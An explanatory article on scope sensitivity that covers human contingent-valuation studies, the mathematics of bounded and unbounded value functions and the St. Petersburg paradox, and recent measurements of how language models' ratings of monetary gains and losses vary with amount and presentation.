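# Scope Sensitivity of Large Language Models' Valuations of Outcomes

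## What scope sensitivity is, and how people fall short of it

Scope sensitivity is how much the value someone places on an outcome changes when only the outcome's size changes, such as the number of lives, animals or dollars involved. Since the 1960s, economists have used surveys to put money values on things that are not sold in markets. In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people's answers might not depend on how much harm was at stake. Psychologists had already found similar behaviour in studies of judgment. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take most of their methods from the human studies and use the human results as a standard of comparison.

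The best known of those studies is *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). Waterfowl migrating across the central United States sometimes land in ponds of waste oil and drown. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues told shoppers that wire nets over the ponds would prevent these deaths, and asked how much their households would pay for the nets. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold rise in the number of birds raised the average by only a tenth. This pattern, in which a valuation changes little or not at all while the quantity at stake changes greatly, is called scope insensitivity.

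About 1,200 people took part at two shopping malls in Georgia in 1991, and each saw only one of the three numbers. The median answer was $25 in every group. Desvousges and colleagues discarded 29 per cent of the answers, including protests against the question, replies without a number and a few enormous sums. The remaining answers still varied widely, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the true rise between the smallest number and the largest could have been up to perhaps $35, which is far less than a hundredfold increase.

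Exxon, which had an interest in the result, commissioned the study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the government to base a damages claim on this kind of survey. The study used contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a way of estimating the value people place on public goods simply because they exist. Desvousges recalled in a 2010 preface that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. After it failed, an expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked that any future survey of this kind show that separate groups of respondents give higher values for greater harm. Economists call this the scope test.

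### A case with some sensitivity

People do not always ignore the numbers so completely. *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) reports on 1985 interviews with 237 residents of Herrin, a small town in Illinois. The town's chlorinated drinking water contained trihalomethanes, chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer two or three decades later. Residents named the largest increase in their yearly water bill at which they would still vote for a filter. The interviewers explained the tiny risks with a chart comparing them with familiar dangers, and by converting them into a number of cigarettes smoked over a lifetime. One randomly assigned group (A) valued three small risk reductions, and the other (B) valued three larger ones.

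| Deaths avoided per 100,000 people a year | Group | Share who would pay nothing | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | A | 87% | $3.78 |
| 0.43 | A | 66% | $11.37 |
| 1.33 | A | 42% | $23.73 |
| 2.43 | B | 58% | $15.23 |
| 4.43 | B | 39% | $26.25 |
| 8.93 | B | 20% | $44.27 |

Later writers repeat the comparison between the smallest reduction in each group, for which people would pay $3.78 and $15.23, about four times as much for a much larger benefit. They usually give the difference in risk as 600-fold. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) gives that factor, with the smaller risk printed as 0.004, and cites Carson and Mitchell's *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (1995). This looks like a misplaced decimal point. The results in the table make the difference about 61-fold, and Mitchell and Carson's original 1986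 report, *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method*, also mentions risks down to 0.04 deaths per 100,000. The two filters would have removed 0.01 and 0.45 parts per million of the contaminant, a 45-fold difference, which is also much closer to 61 than to 600. The response was still far from proportional, but the usual retelling overstates the difference in risk about tenfold.

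The table also shows that residents in group A would pay $23.73 to avoid 1.33 deaths, more than residents in group B would pay to avoid 2.43. The reduction of 1.33 was the largest offered to group A, while 2.43 was the smallest offered to group B. Carson and Mitchell attribute this to strategy, saying that respondents may have overstated their value for the filter they wanted and understated it for the others. The figures fit equally well with people judging a reduction as large or small by comparing it with the others they were offered. Under either explanation, people's valuation of a reduction depended on which others were offered with it, which is a risk for any study that asks for several valuations in one sitting.

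Across all six risk reductions, Carson and Mitchell found that payment grew roughly as a power of the risk avoided. The exponent was between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on how they treated extreme answers and the position effect. An exponent of 1 would mean that payment was proportional to the risk avoided. With the exponents they found, doubling the risk avoided raises payment by 29 to 55 per cent.

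The results of most other surveys of this type fall between those for Herrin and the birds. Kahneman and colleagues collect several examples. Residents of Toronto would pay only a little more to clean all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean those in one region. Households in four western states offered 28 per cent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. In Britain, people offered 29 per cent more for a programme that prevented three times as many road injuries. Even for human lives, one laboratory experiment by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene found no effect when the number saved rose tenfold.

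### Psychophysical numbing

In the studies described so far, the number of beneficiaries changed and the valuation barely did. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) instead held the number of lives saved constant and varied the size of the group they came from. Participants judged a health programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, and support was much higher when the refugees lived in a camp of 11,000 than when they lived in a camp of 250,000. The 4,500 refugees made up 41 per cent of the first camp and under 2 per cent of the second. In a further experiment, participants said how many lives a cure would have to save to deserve funding, and they gave far higher numbers when the disease killed 290,000 people a year than when it killed 15,000.

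The term "psychophysical numbing" comes from the study of the senses. By Weber's law, the smallest change a person can notice in a light or a weight is a fixed fraction of its starting level, so a candle that stands out in a dark room is invisible at noon. If people respond to lives in the same way, each further death makes less impression than the last, and saving 4,500 people seems less significant when the total number of victims is large enough. Compassion fade is a related term for the decline in sympathy and willingness to help as the number of victims grows. Under numbing alone, a second victim adds less to the total response than the first but still adds something, so compassion fade is the stronger claim when it means that the total response falls.

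The participants in these experiments were sensitive to the numbers, but they used them to work out a proportion when the question was about a count.

### Why the response is so flat

Kahneman and colleagues offer the most developed explanation, which they call judgment by prototype. A person who reads about the oil ponds pictures one exhausted bird with blackened feathers and answers based on how that image makes them feel. The image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues connect this to findings outside environmental surveys. People who rate a painful medical procedure afterwards largely neglect how long it lasted and judge it by a typical moment, and people who draw a conclusion from a sample pay too little attention to its size.

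The theory allows for some sensitivity. When people can easily recognise a number as big or small, they treat its size as one more feature of the outcome, and it adds to their feeling about it. In unpublished research by Kahneman and Ritov, people read that various species had declined by various percentages, and said how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to each one. The appeal of the species and the size of the decline had separate, additive effects. These effects should multiply instead, because the same increase in loss ought to matter more for a much-loved animal than for an obscure one.

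Kahneman and Jack Knetsch offered a second explanation in 1992, that people who pledge money are buying moral satisfaction. They pay what it takes to feel that they have done their part, and that sum depends on the giver. The evidence does not clearly separate this explanation from the prototype account. When Kahneman and colleagues compared average responses to 37 public issues, the rankings by expected moral satisfaction and willingness to pay had a correlation of 0.84. But the ranking by political support matched willingness to pay equally well. All these responses may express one underlying feeling about the issue.

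The idea behind numbing is that people perceive numbers by their ratios, which explains why each step up in scale counts for less than its absolute size. But this can't fully explain the bird results. Someone who perceived numbers this way should have felt the increase from 2,000 to 20,000 birds as equal to the increase from 20,000 to 200,000, yet the averages fell by $2 and then rose by $10.

Limited budgets are another possible explanation. People can't pay a hundred times $80 for bird nets on top of their other expenses, so payment has to level off somewhere. Kahneman and colleagues reject this explanation of the surveys because the sums are too small for income to limit them. Their species experiment is also evidence against it, since ratings of importance, which required no payment, followed the same additive pattern as the contributions.

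### Is it an error?

Many environmental economists think that the insensitivity psychologists report comes from bad surveys rather than human nature. Carson and Mitchell (1995) argued that design flaws can produce spurious insensitivity, and their own test found a clear effect of scope. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1995) examines the evidence for insensitivity along similar lines. In one of its examples, a habitat shelters five endangered species, and a researcher tells one group that buying the land will protect all five and another group that it will protect two. The second group may well reason that the purchase would save the other three anyway, in which case both groups are paying for the same thing and should give the same answer. Carson also notes that the result about Ontario's lakes came from a short telephone survey that hardly described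 what respondents would be buying.

Carson and Mitchell cite direct evidence that presentation matters, an experiment in which Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham explained risks with three different visual aids. With one aid, willingness to pay barely responded to the size of the risk reduction. With another it responded somewhat, and with the third it rose almost in proportion. Kahneman and his co-authors reply that people can attend to quantity when prompted by a survey, but that this does not show they weigh it correctly. Both sides can be right. The insensitivity is real under common conditions, but its size varies enough with presentation that a measurement from one question can't be carried over to a differently worded one.

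How much payment should rise with scope is harder to determine. The scope test requires only a detectable increase, and the Herrin survey passes it easily. Kahneman and colleagues apply a stricter rule, the economist Peter Diamond's add-up test. Apart from the effect of having less money left, what people would pay for two goods together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once the first is secured. A response can pass the scope test and fail the add-up test by a wide margin.

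Carson and Mitchell answer that payment should rise less than proportionally, because in standard theory each further reduction in risk is worth less than the one before. But they concede that under the same theory the relation is almost linear for small risks and small sums. Their own figures are far from linear. By one of their estimates, the residents of Herrin implicitly valued a statistical life (the total that a population would pay for each death avoided) at $3.5 million for the smallest risk reduction and at $113,000 for the largest. They see this as a reason for governments to favour small reductions spread over many people. A critic would argue from the same figures that the payments do not measure the value of lives at all.

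Distinguishing what people would pay from how much they value the outcome resolves part of the disagreement. Someone can offer $80 in every version of the question without making a mistake, if they think that 200,000 dead birds are a hundred times worse than 2,000 but that $80 is a fair share for one household. It is also coherent to hold that each further unit of a good adds less value than the last, although this is much harder to defend for human lives than for bird nets or dollars, since the last person rescued has as much to lose as the first. The clearer sign of error is that a person would change their answer after seeing the other version of the question.

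Kahneman and colleagues found such a reversal when they asked visitors to a San Francisco museum about damage to coral reefs and about a cancer that affects the elderly. Visitors who rated a problem before seeing the other expected more moral satisfaction from helping the reefs (3.54 points) than from helping with the cancer (2.84). Those who had already seen the other problem expected more from helping with the cancer (4.18) than from helping the reefs (3.24). Psychologists call the first procedure separate evaluation and the second joint evaluation. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists who conducted the bird study, later observed that separate evaluation demands more of people than markets do, because shoppers see the alternatives and choose between them.

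### Putting the questions to a language model

A language model is trained in two main stages. It first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of mostly human writing. That writing includes ordinary people's flat valuations, but also arithmetic, moral philosophy and many essays that retell the bird study as a cautionary tale, so the model's answers could either neglect scope or account for it. Developers then train the model further on example dialogues and ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and answers the way they want. Both stages can affect what the model writes about the value of a life.

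A language model computes a probability for every candidate for the next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. If a researcher asks it 100 times and gets option A 70 times, they can estimate the probability of A at about 0.7. With some models, researchers can also read the probabilities directly.

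This makes some experiments easier than with people. Unless the software carries over earlier conversations, each prompt starts afresh, so one model can answer each of the 2,000-bird and 200,000-bird questions with no memory of the other. A researcher can also put both questions in one prompt. A model that names a sum spends none of its own money, so a limited household budget can't explain why its answers barely change with the number of birds, though the model may still imitate someone who has such a budget.

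## How value can grow with numbers: proportional, diminishing and bounded

Someone who values 100,000 lives above 10 may value them ten thousand times as much, or only slightly more. A value function, written v(N), describes this relation by giving the value of saving N lives. Discussions of scope sensitivity often run together four properties that such a function can have:

- more is better, so v(N) rises with every further life
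- value is proportional, so doubling N doubles v(N)
- sensitivity diminishes, so each further life adds less value than the one before
- value is bounded, so the total never exceeds some finite limit, however large N becomes

Four simple formulas combine these properties in different ways.

| v(N) | 10 lives | 1,000 lives | 100,000 lives | Rise from 10 to 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000-fold |
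| N^0.3 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 31.6 | 16-fold |
| 1 + log10 N | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3-fold |
| N/(N + 1000) | 0.0099 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 100-fold |

Each formula has its own units, so the numbers can be compared along a row but not down a column. All four formulas give a higher value for each additional life. Only v = N is proportional, with a magnitude exponent of 1. The other three have diminishing sensitivity, but only N/(N + 1000) is bounded. It approaches 1 as N grows and reaches 0.5 at 1,000 lives.

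The logarithm has the weakest response in the table, but it has no upper limit. When N is a power of ten, log10 N is its number of zeros (2 for 100, 3 for 1,000), so multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds 1 to the value. If one life has a value of 1, then 8 billion lives, roughly the world's population, have a value of less than 11. The value keeps growing, though, and reaches 100 at 10^99 lives.

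The bounded formula responds far more strongly over the same range. At small numbers it is almost proportional, with 20 lives worth 1.98 times as much as 10. The nearly flat payments in the bird study correspond to a magnitude exponent of about 0.02, but even N^0.02 grows without limit. The strength of a response to scope is therefore not evidence for or against a limit.

### What choices can reveal

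Suppose a researcher asks whether it is better to save 10 lives or 1,000, and then whether it is better to save 1,000 or 100,000. Anyone who follows one of the four formulas picks the larger number both times. Choices between guaranteed amounts of one good show only how someone ranks those amounts, so every increasing function fits these answers equally well. To learn how quickly the value of additional lives declines, the researcher needs to offer gambles, include a second good to trade against lives, or make an assumption about errors in the choices.

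Gambles help because they make people weigh one difference in value against another. Expected value theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and ranks options by the total. Suppose someone is indifferent between saving 1,000 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 100,000. Under this theory, going from 10 to 1,000 lives is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 100,000. Both steps are worth 2 if value is the base-10 logarithm of the number of lives saved, whereas under v = N the second step is worth a hundred times the first.

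Choices between gambles do not fix the zero or the unit of the scale, and Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* also notes that this is true of such measures in general. Adding 10 to every logarithmic value would not change any choice between gambles, but the threefold rise in the table would become a rise of one third. To claim that someone values 100,000 lives "three times as much" as 10, a researcher needs a natural zero, such as the value of saving nobody. The logarithm can't provide one, because it falls without limit as N approaches 0, and the formula here makes sense only from one life upwards.

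A researcher can use a second good to measure how the value of saving lives grows with their number. Suppose someone thinks that saving a historic library is worth exactly as much as raising the number of lives saved from 1,000 to 1,100. The researcher then asks how many lives beyond 100,000 would be worth the same library. Under v = N the answer is 100, under N^0.3 about 2,450, and under the logarithm 10,000. Under N/(N + 1000) no number is large enough, because the value of saving 100,000 lives is already so close to its upper limit that the remaining increase is worth less than the library. The method assumes that the library is worth the same however many lives are saved alongside it.

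Matching varying amounts of two goods may not reveal how the value of either one grows. Someone who treats each life as equal to $1 million at every scale may value both lives and money proportionally, value both logarithmically, or place an upper limit on the value of both. The constant rate shows only that the two value functions have the same shape.

The remaining approach uses the inconsistency in a model's answers. A researcher can treat a model choosing the larger rescue about 50 per cent of the time as a sign of a small difference in value, and choosing it nearly 100 per cent of the time as a sign of a large one. Thurstonian utility models, which assign each outcome a mean utility and a spread, rest on this idea. But *Time will tell* (Alos-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choices cannot reveal the structure of preferences without an assumption about the noise, and that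 researchers cannot test this assumption independently.

For example, suppose a model picks 1,000 lives over 10 in 90 per cent of runs, and 100,000 over 1,000 equally often. If every value has a random error of the same typical size, the difference in value must be the same for both pairs, as it is for the logarithm. But the model might misjudge each number by a random percentage before comparing the values. How often it picks the larger number would then depend only on the ratio of the two numbers, which is 100 in both cases, and v = N would fit the data just as well. So would every other formula in the table, because they all rank the misjudged numbers in the same order. If the model picks the larger number in every run, the researcher can learn only the order of the values.

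*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can make this assumption unnecessary when they meet a simple condition. People tend to take longer over close choices. A language model that answers with a single letter does much the same computation whether the choice is close or easy, so the response-time method does not carry over directly.

### A certain rescue against a gamble

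One choice distinguishes the logarithm from the bounded formula. The respondent can either save 10,000 lives for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving 1 life or M lives. The researcher raises M to see whether the respondent ever switches to the gamble.

A logarithmic valuer values saving N lives at 1 + log10 N, so the certain rescue of 10,000 lives is worth 1 + 4 = 5. The gamble is worth the average of 1, the value of saving 1 life, and 1 + log10 M, the value of saving M lives. That average is 1 + ½ log10 M, which exceeds 5 when log10 M is greater than 8, or M is greater than 100 million.

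Under N/(N + 1000), the certain rescue of 10,000 people is worth 10,000/11,000, or about 0.909. Saving M lives is worth less than 1, and saving 1 life is worth about 0.001, so the gamble, with an equal chance of each, is worth less than 0.5005. Someone with this value function therefore refuses the gamble however large M is.

| Value function | Takes the gamble over 1,000 certain lives once M passes | Takes the gamble over 10,000 certain lives once M passes |
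|---|---|---|
| N | 1,999 | 19,999 |
| N^0.3 | about 8,100 | about 90,600 |
| 1 + log10 N | 1 million | 100 million |
| N/(N + 1000) | 1 million | never |

Whether the test can tell the logarithmic and bounded valuers apart depends on the size of the certain rescue. With 1,000 certain lives it can't, because both switch at exactly the same point. The bounded valuer refuses every M only when the certain rescue is worth more than about half the limit, since an even chance of the best possible outcome is worth at most half the limit.

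A researcher doesn't know in advance where that halfway point lies. If it were at 10 million lives instead of 1,000, a bounded valuer offered 10,000 certain lives would take the gamble once M passed about 20,000, almost as a proportional valuer would. The researcher could detect such a high limit by offering more certain lives. But the logarithmic valuer's switching point is the square of the certain number, so above about 90,000 certain lives it exceeds the number of people alive. Accepting the gamble therefore rules out only low limits, and a valuer who refuses it at every M tested might still accept it at a larger one.

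The calculation also assumes that people rank gambles by expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes the main alternatives. In expected utility theory, people maximise expected utility, which can be a curved function of value, so utility can have a limit even if value has none. Some philosophers doubt that "how much better" one outcome is than another has a clear meaning apart from choices between gambles, and for them the distinction between utility and value largely disappears.

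Another alternative is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, in which a cautious person gives good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes one of her examples, in which the weight is the square of the probability. The chance of saving M lives then counts for a quarter instead of a half, and the logarithmic valuer switches at 10^16 lives instead of 10^8. The bounded valuer still never switches. Someone's switching point depends on both their value function and their attitude to risk, so a study that reports only the switching point can't separate the two.

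The even odds are useful because some people may ignore very small probabilities. They would refuse a one-in-a-trillion gamble for every M even if their value function had no limit. Beckstead and Thomas note that such a view tends to agree with expected value theory at middling probabilities, so it is harder to use it to explain why someone refuses an even chance.

### Why a fitted curve cannot settle the matter

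Researchers can also fit a formula to answers over a range of numbers and check whether the formula has a limit. According to *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008), the most widely used formulas for fitting utility come from the power family, also known as the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) family. When the exponent r is positive, the curve is N^r, which has no limit. When r is zero, the curve is the logarithm. When r is negative, the curve is −N^r, which rises towards a limit.

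When the exponent is near zero, a tiny change in it can determine whether value has an upper limit. The table below shows three members of the family, rescaled so that all start at 1 for a single life and rise at the same initial rate.

| Exponent | 10 lives | 1,000 lives | 100,000 lives | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 4.11 | 6.30 | none |
| 0 (logarithm) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | none |
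| −0.01 | 1.99 | 3.90 | 5.72 | 44.4 |

At 100,000 lives the bounded curve is only 5 per cent below the logarithm, a gap that ordinary variation between answers could easily hide. Even more precise data would not show whether value has a limit. An unbounded curve that fits answers up to 100,000 lives perfectly could be altered to level off after a million, and it would fit just as well. A bounded curve could likewise be altered to rise without limit beyond the largest number tested.

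The choice of formula determines whether the fitted curve has a limit, because N^r with a positive exponent grows without limit and N/(N + k), for some constant k, approaches one. Comparing the two fits can show which shape better suits the tested range. Any claim about whether the value levels off beyond that range is an extrapolation, which the researcher has to defend on other grounds.

Economists sometimes bound a utility function for mathematical convenience rather than because data suggest a bound. Quantitative macroeconomics mostly uses CRRA functions, but they are unbounded, which complicates dynamic programming, a standard method of finding the best plan over many periods. *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen, 2009) therefore gives a method for bounding them.

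Another approach is to rule out curves that lead to absurd choices. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* does this for money. The paper accepts that any unbounded utility function implies paradoxical behaviour, but considers only paradoxes that arise at realistic levels of wealth. At those levels, relative risk aversion outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 leads to choices that very few people would make. This range corresponds to exponents from 0.25 down to −0.15, so it includes curves with and without an upper limit.

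### The dispute over unbounded value

The dispute began with an eighteenth-century coin game, described in Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954). Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to Paul's expected winnings, so the expectation is infinite. Yet Bernoulli reports that any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats.

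Bernoulli assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. Utility then grows as the logarithm of wealth, and he calculated that the game is worth about four ducats to someone who owns a hundred and about six to someone who owns a thousand. He also quoted a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramér had offered two solutions. In the first, money beyond 2^24 ducats (about 17 million) adds nothing, and the game is worth 13 ducats. In the second, the value of money grows as its square root, and the fair price is about 2.9 ducats. Both solutions make the value of this particular game finite, although only the first puts a limit on the value of money.

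Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back if utility has no upper limit. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a game with prizes of $10^2, $10^4, $10^8 and so on. The logarithms of these prizes double with each throw, so the expected utility is infinite even for someone with Bernoulli's curve. Prizes that make expected utility infinite exist for every unbounded utility function but for no bounded one. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded.

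An infinite expectation justifies an absurdly high price for the game, and it also makes the game worth more than any prize it can pay, since every prize is finite. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two independent games of this kind. Whatever prize the second game pays, a player would trade it for a chance to play the first, even though the first game is no better than the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the standard axioms of expected utility theory guarantee a bound, but its argument shows only that no single outcome can have infinite value. v = N meets that condition because it gives every finite number of lives a finite value. A theory that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, as Beckstead and Thomas assume in most of their discussion, can allow unbounded utility. The problem arises when the theory must also rank gambles like the coin game. A forum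 post, *Utility need not be bounded*, proposes modified axioms that allow unbounded utility even then, by giving the coin game a second-class status.

A related objection applies even when every expected value is finite. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten years, then for a 0.999² probability of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life. Anyone who ranks options consistently must either refuse one of the swaps or be willing to trade a certain good for a tiny chance of a much larger one. Under expected value theory, people with an unbounded value function accept such trades whenever the prize is large enough, while people with a bounded one refuse at some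 point.

Proportional and logarithmic value functions are both unbounded, but only the proportional one leads to long-shot bets at numbers that anyone could encounter. Suppose the choice is between saving 10,000 lives for certain and taking a gamble that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving M lives and otherwise saves 1. A proportional valuer takes the gamble once M passes about 10 million. A logarithmic valuer takes it only when M passes 10^4,000. For comparison, the observable universe contains fewer than 10^100 atoms.

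### What a limit costs

A limit on value also leads to strange choices. Someone who values saving N lives at N/(N + 1000) would choose a 10 per cent chance of saving 100,000 people over a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas argue against such choices. They start with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, then change it to save 10,000 in 99 per cent of winning cases and 999 in the rest. This seems much better, since it risks one life for a likely gain of thousands. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the first.

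Wilkinson takes the other side of the dilemma and accepts long shots. In his main example, a donor can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of eventually creating infinitely many happy lives. He argues that rejecting such long shots in general has worse implications than accepting them, and that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor guides. He cites a finding that jurors are just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This finding gives us reason to doubt the intuition against long shots, but it can't by itself show that accepting them is right.

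If value has an upper limit, the value of a rescue can also depend on distant events that the rescue does not affect. If total value is N/(N + 1000), where N counts everyone saved anywhere, then saving 1,000 people is worth 0.5 when nobody else has been saved, and about 500,000 times less when a million others already have been. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that good fortune in a remote galaxy could make it so much less important to help people here.

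Counting only the lives at stake in the current decision avoids this, but then the total depends on how someone divides their decisions. Ten separate rescues of 1,000 people each would be worth 5 in total, while a single rescue of the same 10,000 people would be worth only 0.91.

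## Models' ratings of single outcomes

The simplest way to find out how a model values an outcome is to describe it and ask for a number. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) trained language models to give short scenarios a single score, called utility. Crowd workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. For example, learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday ranked above learning of it on one's wedding day. Each model was trained to score the more pleasant scenario in a pair higher.

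They graded the models only on whether the two scores in each pair were in the right order. Their printed examples contrast different kinds of event, not different amounts of the same thing. A model that scored a $101,000 prize below a $100,000 prize would lose marks only if the test included that pair. The scores also measure how pleasant an event is for the person it happens to, so the deaths of strangers affect a score only as far as they upset that person. Even a perfect grade would not show how a model's scores change with the scale of an outcome.

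An informal test of gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model behind ChatGPT, produced results closer to those of the bird study. The tester asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that cost X per cent of its staff one working day a week. The model gave the same answer for every X above 25 per cent. Its answers hardly changed when the problem stopped the affected staff from working at all, and they were still out of proportion to the problem's size when the tester asked for written reasoning first. But the insensitivity disappeared when the tester asked all the questions in one chat, starting with the smallest X. This was a quick trial of one now-outdated model, but a far more careful study later found the same contrast between asking the questions separately and asking them together.

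### Ratings of small gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how they would feel about winning or losing small sums of money. In some prompts, the model is about to pick one of two shapes, with an even chance of winning a stated sum or nothing. It then rates how it will feel if it wins, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Other prompts describe a loss. The prompts used 20 sums from £0.20 to £12, and each model did the task 30 times.

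The main experiment covered nine models trained as chatbots. Marks and Vollberg fitted the curve β·x^r to the ratings from separate evaluation, where each prompt described only one outcome. Here x is the sum of money, r is the magnitude exponent and β is the rating for £1. The table gives the fitted exponents, and its last two columns give the curves' ratings for the smallest and largest wins.

| Model | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Rating for winning £0.20 | Rating for winning £12 |
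|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 24 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 46 | 52 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 23 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 17 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 9 | 30 |

The largest win is 60 times the smallest, but every model's rating rises less than fourfold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates a win of 20p at about 24 and a win of £12 at about 27, so its rating depends almost entirely on winning at all rather than on the amount. The models' exponents are much lower than 0.88, the standard estimate for people, although that estimate comes from choices between gambles, not ratings of feelings.

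Chatbot training is probably not the only cause of the flatness. Marks and Vollberg also had ratings from a tenth model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained only to predict text. Its exponent was about 0.07. They treat this result as preliminary, because the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment and the ratings came from an earlier prompt that did not state the odds.

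Eight of the nine chatbots also rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of up to £2 at about 38 on average, and losses of the same size at about −10. When making choices, people usually weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, but people who rated their feelings in a similar task treated the two roughly equally. Training on human approval may make models rate good news too positively. But the base model showed the same asymmetry, so Marks and Vollberg suggest it may come partly from human writing, which uses positive words more often than negative ones.

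### What the ends of the scale do

A rating scale with end points forces some of this flatness. A model that rates a £12 win at 50 has no room left for £1,000. If it gave 50 only to a win of £1 million and rated smaller wins in proportion, £12 would get 0.0006. In separate evaluation the model sees only one prompt's sum at a time, so its rating has to leave room for larger ones. Any rating that keeps rising with the sum must therefore level off before 50. This would happen even if the model valued money in exact proportion to the amount, so levelling off on such a scale is no evidence of a bounded value function.

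The scale's upper limit of 50 visibly affected two of the models. The fitted curves for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini pass this limit at £12, and Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at almost exactly 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left nearly half of the positive side of the scale unused but still barely distinguished a win of 20p from one of £12. It may have reserved the upper half for life-changing sums or treated all small wins alike.

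Marks and Vollberg list as a limitation that they did not repeat the experiment with an open-ended scale or with end points tied to named outcomes. They give two reasons to think that the scale is not the whole explanation. A symmetric scale would not make gains count for more than losses, and the curvature also appeared when they asked about share prices. But the first reason does not address the curvature, and the share-price ratings used the same scale from −50 to +50, so neither shows how much of the flatness would remain on another scale.

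Research on a different task suggests that the choice of scale affects models' ratings. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. They changed one feature at a time, such as the number of points or whether the scale included negative numbers. Each change shifted scores by an average of about a tenth of the scale's length and moved about a fifth of the texts to a different third of the scale. Giving the models detailed scoring criteria did not help.

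A tenth of the scale from −50 to +50 is 10 points, over three times the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of a 20p win and a £12 win. Scores of texts may not behave like ratings of outcomes, however. A change that moved every rating equally would preserve the gaps between ratings but alter the exponent, which depends on the ratios between them. For example, if Kimi K2.5 had rated every win 10 points higher, its exponent for gains would have fallen from 0.20 to about 0.13.

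### Rating outcomes side by side

Marks and Vollberg ran two more versions of the task with two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano. In one, each new prompt included the questions the model had already answered and its replies. In the other, called joint evaluation, a single prompt listed all 40 gains and losses for the model to rate. The table again adds the ratings that the fitted curves imply for wins of £1 and £12.

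| Model | What the model could see | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Rating for winning £1 | Rating for winning £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | one outcome | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | its earlier answers | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | the full list | 0.96 | 0.87 | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | one outcome | 0.16 | 0.17 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | its earlier answers | 0.34 | 0.45 | 21 | 48 |
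| GPT-5 nano | the full list | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 | 18 |

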